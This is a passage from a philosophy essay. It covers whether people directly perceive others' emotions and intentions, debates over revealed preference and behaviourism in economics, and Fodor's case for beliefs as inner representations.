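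These reports fit his view, but they would fit equally well if facial movements only affected how strongly people feel, just as scratching can make an itch worse without being part of it. More recent experiments don't settle the question. In *A multi-lab test of the facial feedback hypothesis by the Many Smiles Collaboration* (2022), Nicholas Coles and colleagues tested 3,878 people in 19 countries and found that people who posed a smile reported feeling happier. This is good evidence that smiling can cause some happiness, but it doesn't show whether a smile is ever part of the happiness.

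Pierre Jacob objected in 2011 that the view faces a dilemma. If expressions are not part of an emotion, onlookers see only behaviour and still have to infer the emotion. If expressions constitute the emotion, anger is nothing more than scowling and shouting, which leaves out how it feels. Krueger replies that an expression can be part of an emotion without being the whole of it, as the tip of an iceberg is part of the iceberg. This is a fair answer to the charge that the view reduces emotions to behaviour.

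The visible part of a mental state may not matter as much as Krueger's view requires. Surgeons sometimes give patients a drug that paralyses the muscles, and occasionally the anaesthetic fails and a patient lies awake in great pain, unable to move or speak. Ken Aizawa cites such patients as evidence that mental life can continue without behaviour. Krueger answers that, on his view, the inner parts should be able to continue without the visible ones. He also suggests that long paralysis may change experience, as it seems to have done for Jean-Dominique Bauby, who dictated a memoir by blinking and described a shifting, dreamlike state. But the surgical patients felt great pain while showing no sign of it, so pain, at least, can occur without its visible part.

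W. E. S. McNeill is sympathetic to the idea that we see mental states, but he raises a further problem. A person can see some of the trees in a wood without seeing the wood, so perhaps we can see part of someone's anger without seeing the anger. Krueger, following Søren Overgaard, replies that some parts are important enough to stand for the whole. A visitor who has seen the main buildings of the University of Exeter can say that she has seen the university, but a visitor who has seen only a pebble from its car park can't. Krueger thinks expressions are more like the buildings.

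However, a smile is part of somebody's joy only if she is joyful, whereas the buildings are part of the university whoever is looking. A shop assistant may smile at customers all day, whether or not she is happy. When she is happy, a customer may, on Krueger's view, see some of her happiness, but he can't tell from the smile alone that she is. In Dretske's terms, he sees her happiness without seeing that she is happy.

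Joel Smith offers the other main model, which does not require behaviour to be part of the emotion. He borrows an idea from Edmund Husserl, who founded phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience. When we look at an apple, we see only the near side, but we experience a whole apple because we expect the far side to appear if we walk round it. Smith thinks another person's misery is similarly present in our experience when we see only her frown. We expect her to go on behaving miserably, perhaps by sighing or answering flatly, and if she does, that confirms our impression of her misery.

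Krueger objects that we still don't see the misery itself. The comparison with the apple supports him, because we can turn an apple round to see its far side, but however long we watch an unhappy woman, we see only more behaviour. Smith, a functionalist, could reply that misery is largely a disposition to behave in certain ways, so the right kind of behaviour should confirm it. That reply makes his model more plausible, but it also makes it an account of how we get good evidence of misery, which people who think we infer other people's mental states can accept.

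### Why a belief has no characteristic look

Philosophers typically restrict the thesis to emotions and intentions, according to Herschbach's *Direct Social Perception and Dual Process Theories of Mindreading* (2015). Spaulding explains why by setting aside the dispute about inference and asking which of our beliefs about other people a perceptual system could produce automatically, without drawing on conscious beliefs and without our controlling what it takes into account. Anger, fear and disgust pass this test when they show in a face. Disgust, for example, wrinkles the nose and raises the upper lip, and most people recognise it even in a photograph. A settled tendency such as jealousy fails the test, because to judge that Dan is a jealous man we have to consider how he would behave on other occasions.

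Intentions divide in a similar way. Suppose a man at a dinner party reaches for a glass. Spaulding, in *On Whether We Can See Intentions*, would say that we can perceive his motor intention, the low-level plan that guides his hand as it grasps the glass. His present intention, what he means to do with the glass now, is harder to make out. He may want to drink from it, hand it to his neighbour or move it from the table's edge. He may also have a future-directed intention, perhaps to stay sober until the speeches, that doesn't show at all.

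Gallagher and Daniel Hutto are more optimistic. They think that when someone picks up a glass of water and brings it to his lips, we can see his intention to drink, and that what we might call his beliefs and desires show directly in what he does. They have a point about the intention, since few others are likely once the glass reaches his lips. But many beliefs still fit the movement. He may think that the glass contains water, gin or medicine that will taste horrible, or that it is his wife's and she won't mind. We can usually work out which belief he holds because we know things that a film of his arm would not show, such as what was in the bottle and what people do at dinner.

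Preferences are even harder to see because they are comparisons. If the man takes water when there is also wine on the table, he may prefer the taste of water, or he may be driving home, or he may not have noticed the wine. The way his hand moves towards the water need not show which. Most of his beliefs and preferences also have no bearing on anything he does that evening. He believes that Paris is in France and prefers mountains to beaches, both during dinner and later when he is asleep.

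A statement of a belief is usually the best perceptible sign of it. If the man says "this is my glass", his neighbours normally take him to believe it. Spaulding holds that they perceive him expressing the belief and not the belief itself. This seems right, since the same words could come from a liar, an actor or a chatbot.

Spaulding concludes that if defenders of direct perception claim only that we see motor intentions, their claim is banal, because people who think we have to infer everything else about other minds can accept it. If they mean that we see present or future-directed intentions, the claim is implausible. Osler (2016) lists Spaulding, Peter Carruthers and Jane Lavelle among those who think direct perception is compatible with theory-theory. Carruthers allows that it can seem to us that we simply see someone's fear, but he thinks fast, unconscious processes that use a theory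 of mind produce the experience. Lavelle (2012), in *Theory-theory and the direct perception of mental states*, likewise concludes that we may be able to observe the things a theory is about, but that we need the theory to do so.

Osler replies that Spaulding hasn't justified limiting the view to motor intentions and passing emotions, and that even the limited view isn't banal, because it belongs to a wider and more radical account of how people encounter one another. Osler has a point, since someone who holds that anger is partly observable has a different idea of what anger is from someone who holds that it is a hidden cause, even if they agree about what the brain does. But Krueger says that phenomenologists want to describe experience, not the mechanisms underneath it. If so, they can't use their descriptions to refute a theory about those mechanisms. Gallagher opposed theory-theory over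 whether understanding other people takes more than perception, and how effortless that understanding feels can't settle the question.

### What people see in moving shapes

Experimenters have tried to find out how much of this is perception. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a film, about two and a half minutes long, in which two triangles and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens and closes. They asked one group of 34 to write down what happened, and only one student described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms. Nearly all the others wrote about living things, usually people, and many described the large triangle as a bully who chased the other two shapes.

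The students evidently found it natural to describe the shapes this way. But they wrote their accounts after the film ended and had time to make up a story, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they saw the bullying or thought of it. They also couldn't be right or wrong about what the triangle wanted.

Tao Gao, George Newman and Brian Scholl dealt with both problems in *The psychophysics of chasing* (2009). They showed people several identical moving discs. In some displays one disc, the "wolf", pursued another, the "sheep", and the task was to find the chase. There was a right answer, because the experimenters had programmed the discs. They also varied how directly the wolf approached. At 0 degrees it always headed straight for the sheep, and at 30 degrees it could head anywhere within 30 degrees to either side. People spotted direct pursuit well, but they did much worse when the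 wolf strayed further, even though it was still closing in. In another task the participants steered the sheep and tried to escape. A wolf that approached less directly could be harder to escape than one that came straight at them, because they didn't notice it in time.

This is better evidence of perception than the students' stories. Someone reasoning about the discs would count a roundabout pursuit as a pursuit, and the participants had every incentive to do so, but it didn't look like one to them. Their visual systems seem to respond to a fairly specific pattern of motion. Spaulding notices that these findings are awkward for her, because people can't help seeing some movements as chasing, yet chasing looks more like a present intention than a motor one. She is inclined to say that chasing can be a motor intention, like grabbing. That saves her classification, but chasing involves an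 aim that lasts through many different movements, so the line between what we see and what we work out may be less clear than she suggests.

The participants detected a pattern that in ordinary life often goes with a desire to catch something, but the discs had no desires. Gao and Scholl showed this more vividly in a later experiment with Gregory McCarthy, *The Wolfpack Effect* (2010). People steered a disc among small darts that moved at random. When the darts kept pointing at the disc, people felt hunted and avoided that part of the screen, although the darts were not following them.

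We make such mistakes about each other too. A reviewer of Spaulding's paper told her that he couldn't help seeing a black teenager on a bus as wanting to mug him, even though he knew about implicit bias and didn't want to be prejudiced. Spaulding replies that the sense of danger is automatic, but that the reviewer can think about what the boy is doing and change his mind about the mugging. Whether or not he can, the fact that he seemed to see the boy's intention gave him no reason to believe the boy had it.

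*Perceiving expressions of emotion* (Butterfill 2015) asks what evidence could show that people perceive emotions, and considers how people sort facial expressions into categories. When a computer turns a fearful face into an angry one in equal steps, people find it easier to distinguish two neighbouring pictures on either side of the boundary between fear and anger than two on the same side. So perception does seem to group faces by the emotions they usually express. But the pictures in the middle of the series don't show a real person's expression, so there is no fear or anger for people to perceive in them.

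### What people can read from a movement

Other experiments use real hands. In a well-known brain-imaging study published in 2005, Marco Iacoboni and colleagues showed 23 people three-second films of a hand grasping a cup, of a table set for tea, and of the hand grasping the cup at the table. They were interested in mirror neurons, cells that fire both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another perform it. The parts of the brain where they expected to find such cells were most active when the hand appeared at the table. Telling people to think about the intention made no difference, and everyone could say afterwards what the hand was about to do. The experimenters concluded that these areas automatically register intentions.

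Spaulding describes this study at length but doesn't think it supports direct perception of anything beyond motor intentions. The design gives a further reason for doubt, because the hand moved in the same way with and without the tea things, so the extra activity must have been due to the setting. If people learned that the hand would lift the cup to drink, they learned it from the teapot and the biscuits. The study also measured brain activity, not how accurately people can read intentions. Mirror neurons have since lost much of their reputation. In *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?* (2022), Cecilia Heyes and Caroline Catmur concluded that these neurons help the brain distinguish such things as types of grip, but don't directly help it work out what somebody intends.

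Meyer and Baggs (2025), in *Why Direct Social Perception Theory Needs To Be More Gibsonian*, recommend the approach of the psychologist James Gibson, who held that the light reaching our eyes carries enough information for us to perceive our surroundings without inference. For intentions, this means asking whether a movement contains information about the intention behind it and whether onlookers pick that information up. Andrea Cavallo and colleagues tested this in *Decoding intentions from movement kinematics* (2016). They recorded people reaching for a bottle to drink or to pour, and showed observers only the reach. The observers could often tell which was which, and did better when the measurable differences between the reaches were clearer. In *To eat or not to eat?* (2013), Katherine Naish and colleagues studied people reaching for food either to eat it or to put it somewhere else.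 They found that the two kinds of reach differed, but observers didn't detect the difference.

A person's movement sometimes reveals a little about what they will do next. Cavallo's observers had an easier task than people usually have in everyday life, because they knew there were only two possibilities. None of the experiments tested whether observers could tell what the people reaching for the bottle believed was in it.

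### Inference and certainty

A woman glances across the table and knows that her husband thinks the guests have stayed too long. She doesn't feel herself working anything out, but she couldn't have known this without knowing how late it was, how early he gets up and how he looks when he is trying to be polite. A stranger with equally good eyesight would see a man looking at a clock. Years of marriage let her recognize her husband's belief quickly, but it is no more visible to her than to the stranger.

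She also would not necessarily know his mind better if she could see it. The people who felt hunted by the darts were not aware of making any inference, and they were wrong. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus that there was another planet, and astronomers in Berlin found Neptune close to where he had predicted. The evidence for a belief is seldom that good, but it is often good enough. Franz's colleagues have seen him go out for a cappuccino at eleven every morning for years, and they have just heard him complain that the pot is empty. They have to infer that he wants coffee, but they can be surer of it than of any mood they think they see in a stranger's face.

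## The view that preferences are only patterns of choice

Franz regularly buys cappuccino when he could have bought tea or kept his money. According to behaviourism about preferences, "Franz prefers cappuccino" is just a short way of saying so. If this is right, his colleagues don't need to infer anything about his mind to know what he prefers, economists don't need the unobservable preferences that Hausman defends, and nobody has to explain how we know about them.

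### Samuelson's programme

Many nineteenth-century economists thought of utility as an amount of pleasure, which nobody knew how to measure. Guala's *Preferences* (2019) describes how their successors tried to get rid of it in two steps. First, between 1906 and 1939, Vilfredo Pareto and John Hicks showed that economists need to know only how people rank the things they might buy. The second step was to replace the ranking with facts about what people actually buy.

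Scientists in other fields had similar ambitions. The physicist Percy Bridgman held in 1927 that a scientific term means only the operations scientists use to measure something. Behaviourist psychologists hoped to replace words like "hunger" with laws that link going without food to looking for it. Both preferred claims about measurements or movements, which anyone can check, because claims about hidden states seemed to leave room for endless argument.

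Paul Samuelson attempted the second step in 1938. He announced that he was "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" and started from choices alone. His main assumption, which economists now call the weak axiom of revealed preference, concerns baskets of goods. If a shopper buys one basket when she could have afforded another, she never buys that other basket when she can afford the first. In symbols, suppose she buys basket x at prices p and a different basket y at prices q, and write p·x for the cost of x at prices p. Then:

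if p·y ≤ p·x, then q·x > q·y

Suppose coffee costs £2 a cup and tea £1, and a woman spends £10 in a week on four coffees and two teas. She could have had two coffees and five teas for £9. If coffee then goes up to £4 and she buys two coffees and five teas for £13, her choices satisfy the axiom, because her old basket would now cost £18. But if coffee falls to £1 and tea rises to £2, and she buys two coffees and five teas for £12, she violates it, because she could have had her old basket for £8.

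Anyone with the receipts and a price list can check this without asking what she likes. Samuelson showed that the standard theory of consumer demand needs little more than this axiom. For example, if coffee becomes more expensive and the woman receives just enough extra money to afford her old basket, the axiom implies that she won't buy more coffee than before. The axiom doesn't rule out longer circles, in which she picks one basket over a second, the second over a third and the third over the first. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker strengthened it to rule these out too. A shopper who satisfies the stronger version buys exactly what someone with a single consistent ranking would buy.

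Samuelson may not have been a behaviourist. The philosopher Philippe Mongin argued that Samuelson never meant to replace the older analysis of preferences, and the historian Ivan Moscati argued that he was never committed to behaviourism. The phrase "revealed preference", which Samuelson introduced only in 1948, also suggests that a choice is evidence of something else, as a rash can be evidence of measles.

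Dietrich and List distinguish the thesis that choices are the only evidence economists may use from the thesis that choices and their patterns are all that economists' theories describe. An economist whose only evidence is choices can still believe in preferences, just as a doctor whose only evidence is rashes can still believe in viruses. So a realist about preferences has to reject only the second thesis, which is a form of behaviourism.

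### How a realist might become a behaviourist

In 2012, Guala objected that Hausman and Mäki's realism tends to collapse into behaviourism. He suggested that behaviourism may be the only defensible reading of rational choice theory that does not explicitly refer to unobservable theoretical entities.

Someone who says that preferences are as familiar as chairs can easily end up treating them as only patterns of choice. The most familiar thing about a boy's preference for chocolate ice cream is that he keeps choosing chocolate. A realist who wants the existence of preferences to be as certain as that of chairs will be tempted to settle for this pattern, which behaviourists also believe in.

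Mäki is more exposed to this danger than Hausman. He calls preferences "observables of sorts", and the most obviously observable thing he could mean is the boy's choices. Hausman accepts that preferences are unobservable, so he has no reason to look for a reading of economics that leaves out unobservable things.

Guala warned that if economists returned to behaviourism, they would have to deny that preferences cause people to act, and they would cut their theory of choice off from psychology and cognitive science. Giving up preferences as causes would be a serious loss. If "the boy prefers chocolate" only means that he picks chocolate, it can't explain why he picks it, just as "it often rains in Bergen" can't explain why it often rains there. Some economists regard the separation from psychology as an advantage.

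### Two men in the same pizzeria

Guala later gave an example of what goes wrong if we equate preferences with choices. Tony and Vincent both go to Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent goes because he prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio. Tony prefers Vesuvio but believes it is closed tonight. The two men make the same choice but have opposite preferences. Samuelson could ignore such cases because he was writing about consumers who know everything relevant about what they can buy.

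Observing more choices helps us identify Tony's preferences only if we know what he believes. If a friend tells him that Vesuvio is open after all, he may get up and go there, while Vincent stays where he is. We can infer what Tony prefers from this only if he believes the friend and isn't going just to please her. We also need to know his preferences to infer his beliefs from his choices. If Tony walks past Vesuvio without trying the door, he may think it is closed, or he may just not like the pizza.

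Guala sees no satisfactory way out of this circle for a behaviourist. Economists can simply state what people believe when they infer preferences from choices, and he thinks this is good science. But beliefs are mental states, which behaviourists wanted to do without.

The problem gets worse when people's choices depend on what they expect of each other. Suppose neither Tony nor Vincent gives money towards the neighbourhood's Christmas fair. Tony would like a fair but expects nobody else to contribute. Vincent hates Christmas fairs and wouldn't give even if everyone else did. An economist who sees only that both men kept their money can't tell whether a promise of support from ten other households would change either man's mind.

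### The umbrella with different numbers

Even if we could watch someone choose among all the acts open to her, her choices wouldn't settle both what she believes and what she wants. In the umbrella example, the walker thought the probability of rain was 0.3, and taking the umbrella scored 8 against 7 for leaving it. We can describe her differently and get the same scores by lowering the probability of rain to 0.1, multiplying all her utilities in rain by 3 and multiplying all her utilities in dry weather by 7/9.

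| | Rain (0.1) | No rain (0.9) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 24 | 56/9 (about 6.2) | 0.1 × 24 + 0.9 × 56/9 = 8 |
| Leave it | 0 | 70/9 (about 7.8) | 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 70/9 = 7 |

The scores are still 8 and 7. The expected utility of an act depends only on the product of probability and utility in each state. We divided the probability of rain by 3 and multiplied the utilities in rain by 3, so their products are the same as before. The fraction 7/9 does the same for dry weather, whose probability went up from 0.7 to 0.9. In general, we can replace the probabilities P with any others, P′, as long as neither set contains a zero and we adjust the utilities to match:

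U′(outcome in a state) = U(outcome in that state) × P(state) / P′(state)

Every act then keeps its score, including calling a taxi, staying at home and betting on the weather.

The two descriptions also imply the same choices after the walker learns something. Suppose she hears a forecast that is four times as likely when rain is coming as when it isn't. On the original description, her probability of rain rises to 12/19, and taking the umbrella scores 8 against about 3.7 for leaving it. On the new one, it rises to 4/13, and taking the umbrella scores about 11.7 against 5.4. The scores now differ between the descriptions, but taking the umbrella scores higher by the same factor on both.

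Decision theorists usually remove the ambiguity by assuming that utilities do not vary with the state of the world. Arriving dry with an umbrella must then be worth the same whether or not it rained. The original description meets this condition because the umbrella is worth 8 in both kinds of weather, but the new one does not, since it makes the umbrella worth 24 in rain and about 6.2 otherwise. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem derives probabilities from preferences, and he needed this assumption to get a single set of probabilities.

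Both descriptions fit all of the walker's choices, so her choices can't show that the assumption is true of her. They can show that she ranks outcomes in the same order in wet and dry weather, but multiplying all the utilities in rain by 3 doesn't change that order.

The assumption that money is worth the same to a person whatever happens is sometimes false. The economist Robert Aumann gave an example in a 1971 letter to Savage. A man's wife needs a dangerous operation, and he thinks she is as likely to survive as to die. Given a choice between a bet on her survival and a bet for the same money on a coin toss, he may well bet on her survival, because money will mean little to him if she dies. Anyone who made the assumption would wrongly conclude that he thought she would probably live.

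It should matter even to a behaviourist which description of the walker is right. Both imply the same preferences between acts, but they imply opposite preferences between two outcomes. On the original description, she would rather have a dry day without an umbrella (10) than a wet day with one (8). On the new one, she would much rather have the wet day (24 against about 7.8). She can't choose the weather, so her choices between acts can't settle which outcome she prefers. We could ask her, or notice whether rain surprises her, but then we would be using evidence about her mind.

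### Economics without minds

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a strict form of behaviourism in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). According to Dietrich and List, Gul and Pesendorfer hold that economists should test their theories only against choices and treat two theories as equivalent if they imply the same choices. They also want theories to represent choices, ideally as the maximisation of something.

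Defenders of this view want partly to keep economics separate from neuroscience, and Dietrich and List share that concern. If an economist predicts that a fuel tax will make people drive a tenth less, a scan of a driver's brain won't show that the prediction is wrong. This is a reason not to replace preferences with brain processes, but it doesn't justify replacing them with choices.

Dietrich and List also object that Gul and Pesendorfer confuse a theory's evidence with its subject. Archaeologists dig up broken pots, but their theories are about the people who used them. Likewise, economists may have only choices as evidence and still be trying to find out what people want. There is also no good reason to fix forever what counts as evidence. Linguists once tried to study only the noises speakers made, without referring to ideas in speakers' minds. They changed their approach after Noam Chomsky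 argued that nobody could explain how children learn a language without supposing that they have an inborn capacity for it. Children hardly ever make certain grammatical mistakes that they would make if they were learning by random trial and error.

Amartya Sen's example of a polite dinner guest shows why an economist might want evidence beyond choices. Offered a large, a medium and a small apple, the guest takes the medium one. If only the medium and small apples are left, he takes the small one. No ranking of the apples fits both choices, because he picks the medium apple over the small one the first time and the small one over the medium the second. He may be following a rule against taking the biggest, or have complicated preferences about which apple to eat in which situation. Dietrich and List point out that we can't tell which from his choices alone, but could find out more by asking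 him.

Gul and Pesendorfer could reply that if the two explanations differ about what he would do on some other occasion, further choices might decide between them, and that if they never differ, economists can ignore the difference. This reply is reasonable for the apples but less convincing for the umbrella. For economists' purposes, they would have to treat a woman who thinks rain fairly likely the same as one who thinks it unlikely but cares more about what happens to her when it rains. A weather service that wanted to know whether people believed its forecasts would have to tell these women apart.

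### Whether economists' theories require mental states

Dietrich and List also argue directly for mentalism, the view that the preferences and beliefs in theories of choice are mental states distinct from choices. Scientists who accept a theory normally accept, at least provisionally, that the things it requires are real, as physicists do with quarks. Economists' best theories require rankings and probabilities that play the roles of preferences and beliefs, and playing such a role is at least a sign of being a mental state. So economists who accept these theories should provisionally accept that the mental states are real.

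Dietrich and List offer this argument to fill a gap in Hausman's, which can persuade only people who already accept everyday talk of preferences. They think anyone who also doubts that talk needs a further reason, and they find one in the success of economics.

A sceptic could answer that economists don't believe in everything their theories mention. They often treat a household as if it were one shopper with one ranking, though they know that husbands and wives disagree. Dietrich and List would say that this simplifies something real, as an astronomer's model of a planet does. However, we call the astronomer's model simplified rather than fictional because we know about planets independently of it. Similarly, we seem to have reason to regard an economist's ranking as a simplified picture of Franz's preferences because we already think he has some. So Dietrich and List's argument relies partly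 on common sense.

In 2016 the philosopher Christopher Clarke defended a more modest form of behaviourism than Gul and Pesendorfer's. He argued that economists can treat preferences as shorthand for choice behaviour without accepting the cruder positivist ideas that often accompany this view. For example, they can use questionnaires or brain scans to predict people's choices and still use "prefers" only as shorthand for those choices. Dietrich and List's complaint about a fixed body of evidence doesn't affect this version.

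Clarke later argued that Dietrich and List's position is less distinctive than it looks. They rely on functionalism, and he thinks functionalist claims turn into claims about how people respond to inputs unless functionalists restrict what counts as a cognitive state in ways they would not welcome. If he is right, a functionalist who says that Franz wants coffee may be claiming little more than a careful behaviourist would. But the behaviourist would have to include how Franz responds to news about the coffee pot, which goes well beyond a record of his purchases.

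### Thoma's defence

Thoma accepts that economists need beliefs, but she thinks they can use beliefs to describe a person's options and still define preferences by choices. Tony ate at Bella Napoli thinking that Vesuvio was closed, so an economist should not count Vesuvio among his options and cannot infer from his choice which restaurant he prefers. On this view, to say that someone prefers one option to another is only to say that she does or would choose it when her options are described in light of her beliefs.

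This deals with the two diners and lets economists ignore the many psychological processes that might lead someone to choose one pizzeria over another. But Hausman points out that, on this view, Tony and Vincent make different choices even though they walk through the same door and order from the same menu. We have to know what each man believed to say what he chose. Thoma can reply that economists may take beliefs as given and leave others to find out what they are. That division of labour is coherent, but it preserves little of the original hope of working only with what everyone can see.

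Hausman also objects that we have preferences about things we will never choose. A voter's preference about who wins explains her vote, but she chooses only how to vote. To predict her vote in the next election, with different candidates, we need to know what she wanted from the previous candidates. Games raise the same difficulty. Suppose a woman decides which town to visit and her husband then picks the restaurant. She may avoid a town because she expects him to pick a restaurant she dislikes, so her preferences about restaurants affect her choice of town even though she never chooses a restaurant.

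A defender of revealed preference can say that she would choose one restaurant over the other if it were up to her. Hausman answers that this is now a prediction rather than a claim about her choices. If it is true, he argues, it is true because she is already disposed to choose that way if she comes to believe that the choice is hers. He thinks this disposition is a mental preference. He is right that it is more than a pattern in what she has done, but that doesn't settle whether it has to be mental.

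### Preferences as total evaluations

Hausman's own account starts from economists' assumptions that people's preferences are complete and transitive, do not change with context, stay much the same over the period the economist is interested in, and determine what people choose, given what they believe they can do. These assumptions are not strictly true of anyone, but Hausman argues that preferences must be the sort of thing they could be true of.

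He concludes that preferences are total subjective comparative evaluations. They are comparative because they rank options, and subjective because people rank options as they understand them, so a man may prefer a dish only because he is wrong about what is in it. He calls them total because they are assumed to determine choices. If the boy's white shirt could change his order without changing his preference, economists could not predict the order from his preferences and beliefs alone.

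In 2018 Erik Angner objected that this makes preferences far too intellectual. Hausman had written that people could reach complete and transitive rankings only by weighing competing considerations. Angner took him to mean that economists must think of preferences as the result of a huge calculation, one that cognitive scientists have shown people don't perform. He added that the economists who built the modern theory after the war refused to say where preferences come from, and he thinks their successors should not define preferences at all.

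Hausman replied in 2023 that nobody performs the calculation because nobody has complete and transitive preferences over everything. Economists idealise, and the idealisation may be close enough for someone choosing among three cars she has already looked into. He grants that Samuelson and others kept quiet about where preferences come from, but he trusts what economists do more than what they say. He uses "evaluation" to mean only a ranking that influences choices. Such a ranking may rest on a whim, and the person may drop it as soon as she thinks about it.

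This answers Angner, but it makes Hausman's view less distinctive. An evaluation sounds like a judgement that one thing is better than another, while a ranking that influences choices, whatever its source, sounds more like a tendency to choose. Hausman still differs from Samuelson's stricter followers because he insists that beliefs and preferences work together, but this distinguishes him less from someone who thinks that preferences are dispositions.

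Thoma's complaint that nobody has preferences as finely specified as decision theory requires also doesn't favour behaviourism, because preferences and choices both depend on more details than anyone can list. She describes drinking coffee one morning for the taste and tea the next because she wanted to be calm for a meeting. An economist can allow for this by distinguishing calm mornings from nervous ones. Hausman points out that the economist may still get it wrong on the morning she has a sore throat, whether he is studying her preferences or her choices.

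### Preferences as dispositions

In *Preferences*, Guala rejects both behaviourism and mentalism. He describes preferences as "belief-dependent dispositions", a phrase he borrows from Hausman. Tony, for example, is disposed to go to Vesuvio when he believes it is open, much as salt is disposed to dissolve in water. But salt dissolves when something observable happens to it, whereas Tony's disposition depends on a belief, so a strict behaviourist cannot use this account.

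Different processes can produce the same disposition. Guala imagines that Tony was once sick after eating pepperoni pizza and has refused it three times since. The first time, he felt queasy at the thought of it. The second time, he felt fine but remembered being sick and decided against it. The third time, he refused it out of habit. All three refusals show the same preference.

With people, the process is usually psychological, but Guala thinks that it need not be. He compares two cases of intransitive preference. A buyer is choosing between three cars, X, Y and Z:

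- on comfort, X beats Y and Y beats Z;
- on speed, Z beats X and X beats Y;
- on price, Y beats Z and Z beats X.

To save effort, she compares two cars at a time and picks whichever is better on more criteria. She prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

A university committee choosing among three job candidates ends up in the same position. One member ranks them Smith, Jones, Brown, another Brown, Smith, Jones, and the third Jones, Brown, Smith. If they vote on two candidates at a time, Smith beats Jones, Jones beats Brown and Brown beats Smith, each by two votes to one. Every member's ranking is transitive, so the circle comes from the voting rule. Presenting the cars differently might help the buyer, but the university would have to change its rules to help the committee.

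Economists also apply the theory of choice to households, and biologists apply it to animals. Laboratory mice work for different kinds of water in a pattern that fits a demand curve. Hermit crabs that receive electric shocks are more reluctant to leave a good shell than a poor one. Guala counts these as genuine preferences and doubts that any single science will explain them all. He would leave committees to sociology, robots to engineering, and humans to psychology.

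A functionalist could accept nearly all of this and add that committees and robots therefore have mental states. Guala replies that this would be worth saying only if a single science of the mental could explain the preferences of people, groups, crabs and robots. They disagree partly about the word "mental". Guala uses it for what psychologists of human decision-making study, while functionalists use it for anything that plays the right role. Guala, Dietrich and List all agree that a preference is more than a record of choices.

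Guala's later view is still realist in the sense that he holds that preferences exist. He compares them to forces in physics, which are real although there are several kinds. He also avoids both drawbacks he described in 2012. Psychologists can explain why human preferences have the shape they do, for example why people tend to mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, and he holds that preferences cause behaviour.

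An old objection to the claim about causes is that it explains nothing. A doctor in one of Molière's plays says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which only means that it puts people to sleep. Saying that Tony refuses pepperoni because he is disposed to refuse it may seem just as empty, since the queasiness, the memory or the habit might seem to fully explain his refusal. But if we mention only the queasiness, we will wrongly expect Tony to eat pepperoni once the queasiness has passed. If we know his preference, we can infer that he would have refused whether the queasiness, the memory or the habit was present, and that he would probably accept if he came to believe that the pizza had nothing to do with his illness. The doctor's answer would also have been informative if the question had been whether the opium or the late hour put the patient to sleep.

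This realism is broader than Hausman's. In 2023 he called Guala's argument about committees, animals and robots compelling and said that his own mentalist account covers only human preferences. But common sense supports the two kinds of claim to different degrees. The mother at the ice-cream counter knows how her son would choose and that he will be disappointed if the chocolate has run out. A hiring committee can prefer Smith to Jones in Guala's sense, but if Smith turns the job down, there is no reason to think that the committee itself will be disappointed, though its members may be.

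## The view that beliefs are inner causes, and the charge that there are none

Hausman and Guala hold that preferences help to cause what people do, but they leave open what inside a person does the causing. Representationalists think Franz went to Starbucks because his mind contained a representation, something like an inner sentence, with the content that there is coffee at Starbucks. Eliminativists agree that folk psychology posits inner states of this kind, but they think people have no such states and so have never believed or wanted anything. Lycan notes that nobody accepts eliminativism without qualification and that its best-known defenders treat it as a plausible conjecture or a good bet. In *Unreal Beliefs* (2025), an issue of the journal Studia Semiotyczne about a book by the philosopher Krzysztof Posłajko, the editors write that hardly anyone defends eliminativism today, chiefly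 because neither ordinary people nor psychologists seem able to do without beliefs. Representationalists still have to answer eliminativism, because they agree with it about what folk psychology claims.

### Fodor's case for inner sentences

In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Jerry Fodor began with how well folk psychology works. In his example, a stranger phones him in New York and asks whether he would like to lecture in Arizona next Tuesday. Fodor accepts and says he will be on the three o'clock flight. The stranger can now expect to find him at the airport on Tuesday. No physicist could have predicted this from the particles in Fodor's body. The stranger predicts it by assuming that Fodor wants to give the lecture, believes the flight will get him there and means what he says.

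In Studia Semiotyczne, the philosopher Amir Horowitz repeats Posłajko's summary of the argument:

1. Folk psychology is extremely successful at predicting what people do.
2. Beliefs are among the things folk psychology posits.
3. The things that extremely successful theories posit are real.
4. So beliefs are real.

Posłajko accepts that people predict each other well but doubts that they use a theory to do it. They may have a skill that works in some other way, and talk about beliefs only when they put the results into words. Horowitz replies that people make these predictions by attributing beliefs, whether or not that counts as using a theory. The third premise looks weaker to me than the first, since Ptolemy predicted the positions of the planets well with circles that don't exist.

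Fodor's other consideration is harder to explain away. Suppose a woman believes that her train will be late if there is snow in the mountains, and then hears that there is snow. She will typically come to believe that the train will be late. Her first two beliefs cause the third, and if they are true, the third must be true as well. The causes of a thought are often also reasons for it, which would be a strange coincidence if what a thought causes had nothing to do with its content.

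Fodor thought computers showed how a physical thing could do this. Suppose a program writes down "Q" whenever its memory contains both "P" and "if P, then Q". It responds only to the shapes of the symbols, but it will never get from true sentences to a false one. Fodor proposed that people think in an inner language whose symbols the brain combines and transforms according to their shape. On his view, someone who believes that there is snow has an inner sentence with that meaning and uses it in the way characteristic of beliefs. Someone who hopes for snow uses the same sentence differently.

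The comparison shows that a physical system can reason without anyone inside it who understands the symbols, but Fodor needed evidence from psychology to show that people reason this way.

### An experiment on believing what one reads

Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum offered such evidence in *Against Dispositionalism* (2018). They hold that beliefs are relations to structured mental representations, and that psychologists can discover what these relations are by studying how people acquire, store and change beliefs. Their account of acquisition draws on work by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who argued that people automatically believe what they read and can reject it only afterwards, with some effort.

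In *You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read* (1993), Gilbert, Romin Tafarodi and Patrick Malone had people read reports of robberies as the text moved across a screen. They told the participants that statements in black were true and those in red were false. Some false statements made a robbery sound more serious, and others less. Half the participants also had to watch for a particular digit in a stream of numbers. Everyone then recommended prison sentences.

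Participants who could give the reports their full attention mostly ignored the false statements. They recommended sentences of about seven years when the false statements made the crime sound worse and about six when they made it sound less serious. Distracted participants recommended about eleven years in the first case and about six in the second. Gilbert and his colleagues concluded that distracted people had believed the false statements and lacked the attention to reject them.

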